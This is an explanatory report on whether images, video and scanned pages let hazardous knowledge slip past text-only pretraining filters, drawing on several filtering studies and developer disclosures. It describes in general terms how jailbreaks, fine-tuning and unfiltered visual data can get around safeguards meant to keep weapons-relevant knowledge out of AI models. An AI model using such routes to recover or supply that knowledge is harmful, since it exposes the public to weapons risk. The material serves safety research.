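# Whether unfiltered images and video undermine text-only filtering of hazardous training data

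## Text filters, multimodal training and the question in dispute

Training-data filtering means removing selected material from the data an AI model learns from, so that the model doesn't learn what that material contains. Developers have long filtered out pornography and abusive language, and some have more recently tried to filter out technical knowledge, chiefly in biology, that could help someone build a weapon. For language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, the main published experiments on such knowledge filtered text and tested models that work only with text. Most leading models now also learn from photographs, diagrams, scanned pages and video, and a text filter may miss what these show. One view is that images and video restore the knowledge that the filter removed. The opposing view is that hazardous knowledge found only in images or video is too rare, or transfers too poorly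 into words, to make much difference.

### Why developers filter instead of relying on refusals

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. The developer then trains it to act as an assistant, which includes refusing certain requests. Refusal training changes how the model responds but does not remove the knowledge. Users can get around refusals with specially worded prompts called jailbreaks. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, they can also fine-tune it by continuing its training on their own data until it stops refusing. Developers who keep a model on their own servers can add classifiers that screen prompts and answers, but Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level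 data filtering* that low-effort jailbreaks defeat these as well. Users of an open-weight model can simply switch external safeguards off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training, has not proved much more robust. Rathi and Radford cite several studies in which a few steps of adversarial fine-tuning restored the knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote a possible explanation from earlier work, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact.

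Filtering removes hazardous material before a model can learn it. The blog post accompanying EleutherAI's study *Deep Ignorance* argues that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help to someone if it never learned the dangerous material. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls strict filtering one of the most promising safeguards for open-weight models, because undoing it often takes far more computation than undoing later training. In the protein models the institute tested, however, the protection did not necessarily survive fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, is also favourable, with reservations about cost, filtering errors and damage to dataset quality. Filtering also does not stop a model from using hazardous information that a user pastes into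 the prompt.

### What a text filter does to a document

A text filter uses a keyword list or a classifier to remove text flagged as hazardous from the training data before training begins. O'Brien and colleagues used both. They first checked each document against a blocklist of about 6,000 terms typical of papers in the hazardous field. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 per cent of the total, went straight into the training set. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, which estimated the probability that a document belonged to the unwanted subject. If the probability was above a set threshold, the researchers removed the whole document. String matching takes little computation and the classifier processed only a small share of the data, so filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. In a stricter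 variant, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic scored every document with a classifier and removed those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hazardous text but also more ordinary chemistry and biology. Rathi and Radford instead use a classifier to mark individual tokens. They then either ignore the model's errors on those tokens during training or replace the tokens with a placeholder, and keep the rest of the document.

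All these methods work on text. Unless an image or video shows readable text, a text filter can assess it only by the accompanying words, such as a caption, a transcript or the surrounding page. The dispute is about visual-only content, meaning information in an image or video that is not stated in any accompanying caption, transcript or readable text.

### How a model takes in images

A language model turns each token of text into a vector, a list of numbers, and works on the sequence of vectors. Images have to be converted into vectors too. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, uses a typical arrangement. A separate network called an image encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 16 by 16 grid of visual tokens, 256 in all, each representing a square of 14 by 14 pixels. The model then processes the visual tokens alongside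 words. Video usually enters as a series of still frames, each converted in the same way.

Developers introduce images at different stages of training. An adapter-based model, such as Flamingo or LLaVA, starts as a finished language model, to which the developer attaches an image encoder through a connecting piece that translates image features into vectors the language model can use. A natively multimodal model, such as Chameleon, trains on text and images together from an early stage. Images can affect the answer to a text-only query (a question in words, with no image attached) only if image training changes parameters that text also uses, as it normally does from the start in a native model. If the developer of an adapter-based model freezes the language model's parameters, the image data cannot alter that answer, because the query never passes through the adapter. *Towards Physics of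 Multimodal Pretraining* reports that models given images late relied on what they had already learned from text, so an experiment on such a model could understate what a native one learns from images.

### Three training objectives

What a model learns from an image depends on what it has to predict, and three objectives matter here.

In the most common training objective, the model receives an image and predicts the accompanying text. Given a photograph of a heron and the caption "a heron standing in shallow water", it predicts the caption word by word, and training corrects it only for wrong words. The colour of the bird's legs is in the visual tokens, but training doesn't penalise the model for ignoring it, because the caption never mentions legs. Visual-only content is by definition what the accompanying words leave out, so this objective provides little direct training signal for learning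 it.

Image generation reverses the task, so the model receives the caption and has to produce the heron. Many systems do this by starting from random noise and working back to a clean picture. The colour of the legs now matters, because training corrects differences between the generated bird and the photograph. The model can therefore learn many details that no caption describes.

The newest objective needs no captions. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence*, render the pages of scientific documents as images, discard the blank areas and train the model to predict the features of each next piece in page order. A prediction scores well if it is closer to the true next piece than to other pieces in the same batch. On a bicycle manual page with an exploded drawing of a wheel hub, the model would have to predict the next washer along the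 axle as well as the next line of print. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a scientific model, already uses this objective in pretraining, mixed with ordinary text. The objective does not require text extraction, so a developer who wanted to run a text filter over the pages would have to extract the text for that purpose alone.

### The two positions

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in the ETH Zurich study *Modal Aphasia*, are the clearest named proponents of the view that filtering one medium can leave a concept in the model. They point out that developers tend to apply safeguards to one medium at a time, and that a concept removed from one may remain accessible through another. They imagine a developer who tries to stop a model from generating nude images by deleting every training image whose caption mentions nudity. Explicit images with bland captions remain, and the model can learn from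 them. Applying this argument to written answers about weapons-relevant biology is an extrapolation, because the harm in the example is an image and the safeguard they tested was refusal training.

The argument needs two more premises. The first is that images contain a useful amount of technical knowledge. Zhang and colleagues make a similar argument in work unrelated to safety, saying that figures, typeset equations and page layouts carry information that is lost when documents are converted to plain text. The second is that a model can learn from small, scattered pieces of information. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that learned basic French from stray phrases in English web pages. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly thorough filtering. If both premises hold for hazardous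 subjects, a model trained on filtered text and unfiltered images could recover much of the knowledge its developer meant to exclude.

Nobody appears to have defended the opposite view at length, so this paragraph reconstructs it from its premises. People who work out a technical procedure generally write it down. The quantities, conditions and order of the steps are mostly in the text, and the figures illustrate them. If a filter removes the paper and the developer also removes its figures, little is left, and it is scattered among a vast number of unrelated images. Even if a model learns from what is left, it may not be able to put that knowledge into words. Doing so depends on cross-modal transfer, which means using in one medium something learned in another. Here the sceptic can cite evidence from the other side, since the main finding of Aerni and colleagues is that models can reproduce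 pictures they fail to describe.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* found that adding captioned images to a fixed amount of text slightly lowered the model's scores on language tests. This is the closest thing to general experimental support for the sceptic, but it is weak evidence. The researchers attribute the drop largely to the unusual style of caption text, and the tests covered common sense and general knowledge, so an average score could easily hide a gain in one narrow technical subject.

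Some experts on filtering have taken neither side. Casper and colleagues list extending data curation to other media as an open problem. O'Brien and colleagues name their study's text-only design as a limitation and ask for multimodal models to test.

### Five conditions for a leak

Unfiltered images can undo a text filter only if five conditions hold for the same piece of knowledge: it exists in visual form, it gets past the filter, the model learns it, the model can use it in an answer, and it adds to what the filtered text already teaches. The outcome depends heavily on how often each condition holds. To use invented numbers, if four in five of the remaining items meet each successive condition, about a third meet all five. If only one in five do, about three in ten thousand meet all five. One failed condition is enough to stop images from undoing the filter, but it has to fail for nearly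 all the knowledge that matters, because a few crucial items might be enough to restore an ability.

A harmless example illustrates the conditions. A developer wants a model that cannot explain how to tie knots, and has filtered out all writing about knots. The training data still includes a video of a sailor tying a knot she invented, which nobody has ever described.

The video may not show how to tie the knot. If the sailor's hand covers the rope as one end passes under the other, the frames show a loose rope and then a finished knot, but not the step between them. The camera also doesn't record how hard she pulls.

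Whether a clear video gets past the filter depends on the text that comes with it. A keyword list has nothing to match in a silent clip whose file name is a string of digits. The filter may well remove the same clip if its title is "my new knot" or if it has a spoken commentary that the developer has transcribed.

Even if the clip gets through the filter, it may teach the model nothing. The developer may keep only one frame every few seconds and miss the moment the rope crosses. If the training task is to predict the caption "a woman on a boat", the model's error does not depend on what the rope does. The clip also appears only once among an enormous number of others.

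A model that has learned the knot may be able to draw it or recognise it in a photograph, but still give useless instructions when someone asks in words. Models seem to recall facts through partly separate routes for images and text. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* that when a model had learned a fact from images, unlearning it through written descriptions left its accuracy on images almost intact. How much this separation protects depends on the request, because a user who asks for a drawing or attaches a photograph of a half-tied rope does not need the model to answer from words alone.

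Finally, even if the model explains the knot perfectly, it may have worked it out from the remaining text on shoelaces, braiding and surgical stitches rather than from the video. Casper and colleagues ask more generally whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless data that a filter rightly approves. A weak filter also lets a model learn hazardous material from text alone. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose removed about a third of their model's above-chance score on a test of hazardous knowledge, and the model needed no pictures to keep the rest. Only a comparison with a model trained on the same filtered text, without the video, would show what the video contributed.

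The conditions also conflict, because the words that would help a model connect the sailor's hands with written instructions are largely the words that would let a filter find the clip. A filter can easily remove a video with full commentary, which would teach the model well. It would miss a video with no commentary, but at least under caption prediction, the model would learn little from that video that it could put into words. A leak is most likely when there is enough language near the image to tie it to a topic, but the wording is too sparse or too odd for the filter to flag. One example is the code words that, according to Aerni and colleagues, some online forums use for harmful subjects.

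## What the text-filtering studies tested and what they left out

Images can restore only the knowledge that text filtering removed, so the amount removed matters. O'Brien and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford each trained language models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and tested both kinds of model on the same written questions. Filtering reduced what the models knew, by amounts that varied widely with the method and the test. None of the studies added images to see whether they would restore that knowledge.

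### Harmless stand-ins and paired models

A public test of real weapons knowledge would reveal some of it, so researchers use proxy benchmarks, which test harmless knowledge close to the hazardous kind. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Chen and colleagues also took their questions from the WMDP collection, but their filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Rathi and Radford could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they instead chose medicine as their forget domain, the subject a filter should remove. Their retain domain, which the filter should leave intact, included the neighbouring subject of biology.

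A low score doesn't prove that a filter worked, because a small model may never have learned the subject anyway. Each team therefore needed unfiltered models for comparison. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The first 500 billion tokens came from some 410 million English web documents. The last 50 billion, used in a final stage called annealing, were half web pages and half academic papers, encyclopaedia articles and instruction-following examples. Filtering shrank the collection, so the filtered models went through it slightly more than once to reach the same total. Chen and colleagues instead drew on a larger pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. With either method, a gap in scores within a pair is good evidence of what the filter did.

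The WMDP-Bio questions are partly guessable. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and that three existing language models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when shown only the options. They dropped the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly this way and kept 868. They also used a "cloze" format, in which they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice. This format is harder because the model never sees the options together, so it cannot compare them and rule some out.

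### How much knowledge the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two filters. The strong filter used only the blocklist throughout. The weak filter added the classifier in the annealing stage, so it deleted fewer documents in that stage. The table gives the results in per cent. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice test of school and university subjects.

| Training data | Documents removed, main stage | Documents removed, annealing | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU |
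|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Weak filter | 8.4 | 5.0 | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Strong filter | 8.4 | 9.4 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the cloze questions, but better than that on multiple choice, where the weakly filtered model scored 9 points above chance and the unfiltered model 18. To check whether the filtered model was merely unused to exam questions, the researchers trained both it and the unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more of them. Both gained about two points and the gap remained, which suggests that the filtered model knew less. It is less clear why the filtered model still scored 9 points above chance. Some of that may be skill at multiple choice, and some may be knowledge from text that the filter missed or had no reason to remove.

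The blocklist caught 98 per cent of the held-out documents on the unwanted subject, but in the test set that also included ordinary web pages, more than half of what it flagged was about something else. General scores barely changed despite these false positives, and O'Brien and colleagues came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. They were more worried that their classifier, trained almost entirely on scientific papers, might not recognise the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article. They therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added these to the classifier's training data. An image differs from a scientific paper much more than any of these rewritten texts do.

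Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Their unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. They give the model's size only as "medium". Scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, prose and code did not drop significantly.

Chen and colleagues compared six classification methods on test documents that a language model had written. The best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions on what to flag. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Running the large model over all the training data would have cost too much, so the team tried it as a second check on what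 the small one flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suspect that real training documents differ too much from the machine-written ones. They used the small classifier alone. Even with text alone, a classifier's accuracy on the test set was a poor guide to how well it worked as a filter.

The most striking number comes from Rathi and Radford, who report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and measured how well each predicted the text of medical papers. Suppose a filtered model, trained with an amount of computation C_f, reaches a certain prediction error, and an unfiltered model would reach the same error with a smaller amount C_u. The slowdown is then

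slowdown = C_f / C_u.

When the researchers replaced individual medical tokens in the training data with a placeholder, the largest model predicted medical papers about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

Rathi and Radford point out that prediction error makes token-level filtering look more effective than it is, so they also asked the models questions. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free-response answers to common health questions, the models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. One of them, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, answered that a cold is characterised by "a lack of heat". The token-filtered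 models did slightly worse than the unfiltered model on biology and showed no noticeable loss on other subjects.

Token filtering probably did better than document filtering because medical language is spread thinly over the web. About 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier flagged only 18 per cent, and about half the tokens in those weren't medical. It therefore removed much harmless text and left many medical fragments in documents about other things. The difference between a 30-fold slowdown with document filtering and a 7,000-fold slowdown with token filtering suggests that the models learned a good deal from those fragments. This gives some support to the view that scattered images could matter. However, the fragments were words, which the models were trained directly to predict, and medicine is a far more common subject than weapons-relevant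 biology.

### Attempts to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models the missing subject, as an attacker might, by fine-tuning them on 24,453 scientific papers from the same body of work as the exam questions. The models were trained on the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They improved but still scored below the unfiltered model. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model. This is a later stage of training that scrambles the model's internal activity when the subject comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it, and so did fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. Fine-tuning on those articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

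The researchers don't claim that this would stop a determined attacker. They note that 300 million tokens is not very much, and that someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run thousands. They expect good data to be the harder thing to get, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Rathi and Radford kept fine-tuning until their models had caught up with the unfiltered ones on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to catch up as one treated with a leading unlearning method, while one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. Every model did catch up, so filtering had not made them unable to learn medicine.

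The fine-tuning result is only rough evidence about images. Since 305 million tokens of concentrated expert text did not fully restore the knowledge, sparsely scattered pictures seem unlikely to do better. But fine-tuning is a short burst at the end of training, whereas a natively multimodal model would see the pictures throughout, and early exposure seems to matter a lot. When Rathi and Radford left the text unfiltered for the first 40 per cent of training, the filter became about ten times less effective. The comparison also assumes that the expert text contains more of the relevant knowledge than all the unfiltered pictures do, which is plausible for most subjects but would be wrong for one whose crucial knowledge is hard to write down.

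O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, then mixed the results into the annealing stage to further reduce what the filtered models knew. But on several of their tests, scores were more likely to rise than fall. The researchers suspect that even false biology text made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick up cues in the questions. Biology images might have the same effect. A multimodal model could then score higher on WMDP-Bio without learning any hazardous facts from the images, and the higher score would look like evidence that it had.

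Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but when given it, the model did nearly as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to filtering mostly prevented this, but combining the abstracts with fine-tuning defeated every defence the researchers tried. So the filter had removed facts but not the model's ability to understand and apply them. If images supplied the missing facts, the model would already have most of what it needed to use them. But reading a fact in the prompt is about the easiest way for a model to get it, and these results don't show whether a model could recall a fact from a picture it saw during training.

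### Where images appear in the three studies

In the limitations section of their 2025 preprint, O'Brien and colleagues write that they "only study unimodal 6.9B parameter language models". Unimodal models handle a single medium. They also list other restrictions, such as using multiple-choice tests and not giving the models the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In the 2026 ICLR conference version, they call this experimental setting as a whole the "principal limitation" of the work. They list multimodal models as future work in both versions but don't predict what that work would show.

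WMDP-Bio measures factual knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues note that real biological risk may depend on other abilities, including reasoning about images. They mention harder biology tests by other researchers that include pictures, but they did not use one. Their filtered models could not have taken such a test because they could not accept images as input.

Chen and colleagues never mention images or video. They write about "documents" throughout, and every test they report uses only text. For further work, they suggest better classifiers, ways to trace an ability back to the examples that produced it, and checks on whether fine-tuning undoes the filtering. Nothing in the post suggests that they considered other media and set them aside. They also don't say whether Anthropic has used the filter in training any released Claude model.

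Rathi and Radford trained on text alone and don't discuss filtering for models that also learn from images, either in the main paper or in the appendices. They mention vision once in their discussion, where they suggest that methods similar to those used in computer vision to mark out objects with few or no human labels could help to label text. They also recognise a related weakness in their classifier, which removes tokens that are about medicine, while the ideal filter would remove whatever makes a model better at medicine. They accept that some influential tokens may therefore be missed. An unlabelled diagram could be influential in the same way, though they don't draw the parallel.

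Researchers began with text largely because of cost. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing for their training runs, and stopped each run at 550 billion tokens partly for financial reasons. To test images properly, they would have needed to train several more models and collect and process image data for each.

### What developers disclose about their own filters

Companies that train multimodal models could in principle answer the question from their own records, but they publish little. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements about filtering from several developers, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. None gave precise details of what data the company had filtered, how it had done so, how much it had removed or how it had judged the result. In the accompanying blog post, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies withhold these details because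 of competition and the risk of copyright lawsuits.

The most detailed account of filtering weapons knowledge concerns gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 and trained on "a text-only dataset." OpenAI filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear filters from GPT-4o's training. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI researchers report that the company also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. This kind of test can show what the finished model is able to do, but OpenAI would have had to publish results for an otherwise identical unfiltered model to show how much the filter reduced its hazardous knowledge.

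OpenAI used a filter for weapons knowledge when training GPT-4o, which works with images, and later found the filter usable on plain text. It may have applied the filter only to GPT-4o's text, applied it to captions as well, or checked pictures separately. The account of gpt-oss is consistent with all three possibilities.

OpenAI describes the data filtering for GPT-5, which also accepts images, in one general paragraph. It says it takes steps to reduce personal information and uses safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive content. Its only example of such content is explicit material, such as sexual content involving minors. The paragraph doesn't mention weapons knowledge or distinguish between text and images.

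Google trained Gemma 4, an open-weight model family, on text, images, audio and code. NVIDIA's page for the 31-billion-parameter version lists filtering for child sexual abuse material, sensitive data, quality and safety. The list follows a description of all the training data, so some of this filtering presumably covered images. But "safety" could include technical knowledge about weapons, or it could mean only violent and abusive content, which a classifier can often recognise from the picture itself.

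None of these statements about GPT-5, gpt-oss or Gemma 4 describes a filter that looks for weapons-relevant knowledge in images or video. A developer may have such a filter without disclosing it, either for commercial reasons or because a description would help people get around it. A developer might also leave images unfiltered without making the model more dangerous, if the images contained little of use or the model could not put it into words. The lack of a description doesn't show that a company investigated the risk and found it harmless. To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know which media the filter covered and how a model trained without it performed.

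### What carries over to a multimodal model

Some of the text-only findings should hold for multimodal models. If a developer adds many images to the same filtered text, the text will still lack the deleted papers and web pages. O'Brien's weakly filtered model scored 34.0 per cent, which roughly indicates how much a model can learn from the remaining text. The unfiltered model scored 43.0 per cent, and the gap roughly indicates how much lost knowledge images could restore.

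Those two scores are the start of a measurement of the leak fraction, the share of the ability removed by text filtering that unfiltered visual data gives back. Call the score with unfiltered text U, the score with filtered text F, and the score with filtered text and unfiltered images M. Then

leak fraction = (M − F) / (U − F).

If adding images to the weakly filtered text hypothetically raised the score from 34 to 36, the leak fraction would be 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The three studies report values for U and F but not for M. Even those values are imperfect, because training on images can change a model's scores for reasons unrelated to hazardous content, as it did in the Meta and Oxford experiments. For a fair comparison, the models used to measure U and F would also have to be trained on images, with the hazardous ones removed.

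The gap in the experiment by Chen and colleagues is only 2.9 points, so the test could easily miss a modest leak. A leak of one fifth would move the score by about 0.6 points, hardly more than the uncertainty they report on a single score. The conclusion also depends on the measure used. If images cut the 7,000-fold slowdown reported by Rathi and Radford to 700-fold, nine tenths of the slowdown would be gone, yet the model might still fail every medical exam. The same result could then be cited as evidence either for or against the claim that images undo filtering.

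The explanation that O'Brien and colleagues give for their success is also a reason to doubt that the text results transfer smoothly to models also trained on images. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic language sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that toxicity is a tendency, which a model can show without precise knowledge, whereas scientific facts are precise and come from a small subset of the training documents. Removing those documents therefore removes the facts. If this is right, filtering works because hazardous knowledge has few sources, and it should work less well when a model has another source the filter doesn't reach. Images might be such a source, depending on how much they teach that the model could otherwise have learned only from the deleted documents.

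The leading multimodal models are also far larger than any model in these studies. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew, but their largest had only 1.8 billion parameters. They warn that the trend could reverse, because very capable models might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples the filter misses, and they ask for experiments on models of more than 7 billion parameters. Unfiltered images could add to the samples that a text filter misses.

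The choice between deleting documents and deleting tokens may also change when documents contain images. Rathi and Radford show that token filtering works better on text alone. But it would leave any figure on the page in place unless the developer chose to remove it, whereas deleting the whole document would normally remove the figure too. Token filtering, which removed the most knowledge in the text-only experiments, could therefore leave more hazardous images in a multimodal dataset than document deletion would, although it would also remove words that might have helped the model interpret them.

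## What a text filter catches and misses in image and video data

A text filter can miss content in an image or video because no words describe it, or because the words exist only as pixels or sound and nobody has converted them into text. Text recognition and transcription can convert those words, but a developer can catch purely visual content only through its context or by examining the image or video itself.

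### What counts as visual-only

A piece of information in an image or video is visual-only if no caption, surrounding text, speech or readable writing in the same training example states it. A single photograph can contain some information that is visual-only and some that isn't. A fact is still visual-only even if another web page states it, although the picture may then add nothing to what the model learns from text.

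A text filter can catch visual-only information if the accompanying text names the subject. For example, an origami diagram might have the caption "how to fold a paper crane". Only the drawing shows the folds and their order, but a filter looking for origami would still flag the caption and remove the diagram.

How much of a narrated demonstration is captured in words depends on the narrator. "Fold the left corner to the centre line" describes the step, but "now bring this over here" can't be understood without the picture. A silent demonstration is entirely visual except for what is stated in a title, on the surrounding page or in writing on the screen.

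A scanned page of typed folding instructions contains only text, but a text filter can't read it until the developer runs text recognition on the page. If the page also has drawings, they may show things that the text leaves out.

Charts are harder to classify. In a bar chart of monthly rainfall, the title and axis labels are readable text, but a reader may have to work out the value for July by comparing the bar's height with the scale. That value is visual-only unless it is also printed above the bar or given elsewhere in the document, such as in a table.

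So a text filter can catch visual-only content, as with the crane diagram, and miss content that is entirely in writing, as with the scanned page. The amount of content that gets past a filter would therefore be a poor estimate of the amount of visual-only content, and vice versa.

### How each kind of data passes through the filter

A text filter can read an image's caption and perhaps its file name. On the web, the caption is usually alt text, a description that a page's author attaches for people who cannot see the image. *OBELICS* (2023), which describes a large dataset of illustrated web pages from the AI company Hugging Face, notes that alt text is typically brief and often ungrammatical. If the filter flags a caption, the developer will normally drop both the caption and the image, since an image without a caption is no use for caption prediction. Images whose captions don't reveal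 the subject stay in the data. *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a dataset for Indian languages, reports a filter for explicit images that searched file names and alt text for banned words and removed the whole document if it found one, without examining the picture.

On a web page with images between paragraphs, the filter has much more to read. The median page in OBELICS has one image and 677 tokens of text. Its builders filtered text paragraph by paragraph, filtered images separately by features such as size and web address, and then filtered whole pages. If a developer removed only the hazardous paragraphs, the figure below a deleted paragraph could stay, as it could under Rathi and Radford's token filtering. Deleting the whole page should work fairly well, because on 90 per cent of the 250 pages that the OBELICS builders inspected, every image was clearly related to the text. However,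 30 per cent of those pages had an image containing at least one written word, and 5 per cent had images of slides, tables, scans or similar structured text. A filter that reads only the page's own text would miss these words.

A text filter can also miss copies of an image it has removed elsewhere. OBELICS contains 353 million images, of which 298 million are unique. Its builders removed images that appeared more than ten times but deliberately kept less common duplicates, because the text around each copy tends to differ. If a filter deletes one page for its wording, a copy of the same figure may therefore survive on a page whose text passes the filter. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes how the company fingerprinted images whose owners did not want them used and removed every instance from the training data. A developer could use the same method to remove other copies of any image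 that a text filter had deleted along with its page.

For video, the filter can read the title, the description and a transcript of the speech. Dropping the whole clip when the transcript is flagged removes the frames too, but cutting only the flagged sentences leaves them in. In some cases the developer uses only the transcript, so anything shown only in the frames is gone before any filter runs. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than a million hours of video, "represented in part through transcripts, captions, or metadata", which leaves open whether the model was also trained on frames. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, does describe training on frames, with instructional videos and first-person recordings among the sources. After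 text filtering, such a collection would still contain demonstrations with little speech, or with speech that barely mentions the subject.

A document page is easy to filter if the developer converts it to text. For Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's researchers collected three million PDFs from a public web crawl and four million internal documents. One model located the text blocks and figures and determined the reading order, and a second, with 72 billion parameters, recognised the contents of each region. A filter could check almost everything written on such a page. Zhang and colleagues trained directly on page images, but they also converted the same documents to text for comparison. This produced about 80 billion text tokens, compared with 20 billion visual tokens. A developer who converted documents for filtering could then delete the page images that match flagged text. Deleting single pages would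 tend to leave figures with few words around them, since a figure may be on a different page from the text that explains it. The developer could avoid this by deleting whole documents.

The order of processing steps also matters. When the Qwen3-VL team prepared illustrated books, they removed stretches of pure text and required a minimum ratio of images to text. A hazard filter run only after such a step would have fewer words to identify a book's subject from.

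### Machine-written captions

Because alt text is so poor, developers now often have a model write new captions. The Qwen3-VL team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to write a fuller description from each image and its original text, covering the attributes of objects, their positions and the context. Recaptioning has two opposite effects on filtering.

Machine-written captions can turn details that appeared only in an image into text. A model trained on these captions learns to predict those words directly, which may also make the details easier to recall in words later. A developer who filters the original alt text and then rewrites the captions could therefore add hazardous text to the dataset after the filter has run.

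Recaptioning also gives the filter more text to check, provided that the developer runs it on the new captions. This would be easy to add to a pipeline like Qwen3-VL's, which already removes near-duplicate images by comparing only their rewritten captions. It would also take little computation, since O'Brien and colleagues needed little to filter text, and captions are short. Generating the captions takes far more, but a developer who wants them for training will already have done that. The Qwen3-VL team also generated detailed, timestamped captions for video, so a filter could in principle find the part of a silent clip that shows an unwanted subject.

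In *CaptionQA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much captions leave out. They wrote 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images and discarded those that a language model could answer without seeing the image. They then had various models caption the images, and a separate language model tried to answer the questions from the captions alone. Compared with answering from the image itself, accuracy fell by 9.2 to 16.4 per cent for the strongest proprietary models and by 11 to 32.4 per cent for open ones. In one of the four domains, made up of scenes for robots and frames from first-person video, the loss for open models exceeded 40 per cent. This domain is the closest of the four to a filmed demonstration, so captions may be least complete for the kind of material where text filtering most depends on them.

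*Read Before You Use* (2026) reports a similar test on 245 stored records that contained enough information to answer a question. After the researchers replaced the images with captions, 60.8 per cent of the records still did when GPT-4o-mini wrote the captions, and 67.3 per cent when a small Qwen3-VL model wrote them. The captions usually described the general scene but lost specific details. In a screenshot, for example, they left out a small loading symbol or mistook it for a gear.

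A filter would probably miss less than these figures suggest. It only needs to recognise the subject, and a caption that gets the order of the folds wrong may still mention a paper crane. But a captioning model that doesn't recognise specialised equipment may call it "a metal device on a table", which no filter would flag. Neither study tested a hazard classifier on captions, so the classifier's error rate could be much lower or much higher than these losses suggest.

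Missing details are also less of a concern if the developer filters the final captions, because the filter then checks the same words that the model learns to predict. A detail that the captioning model left out gets past the filter, but training on caption prediction does little to teach the model that detail. This argument does not apply to models that also learn to generate images or to predict the next piece of a page, so filtering captions leaves a larger gap for them.

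### Classifiers that examine the picture

Developers already filter training images directly, mostly for pornography. *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web documents, ran two detectors and deleted the entire document if both flagged an image in it. This removed 0.5 per cent of the images. A later check found no explicit images among 1,000 that were kept, while 63.4 per cent of 1,000 removed images were explicit. *MINT-1T* (2024), a similar dataset, also discards a whole document for a single flagged image.

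Finding none in a sample of 1,000 is reassuring, but the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or roughly a million images in a collection the size of OBELICS. That might be tolerable for pornography, but if a handful of technical diagrams could restore an ability, a developer would need to check a much larger sample.

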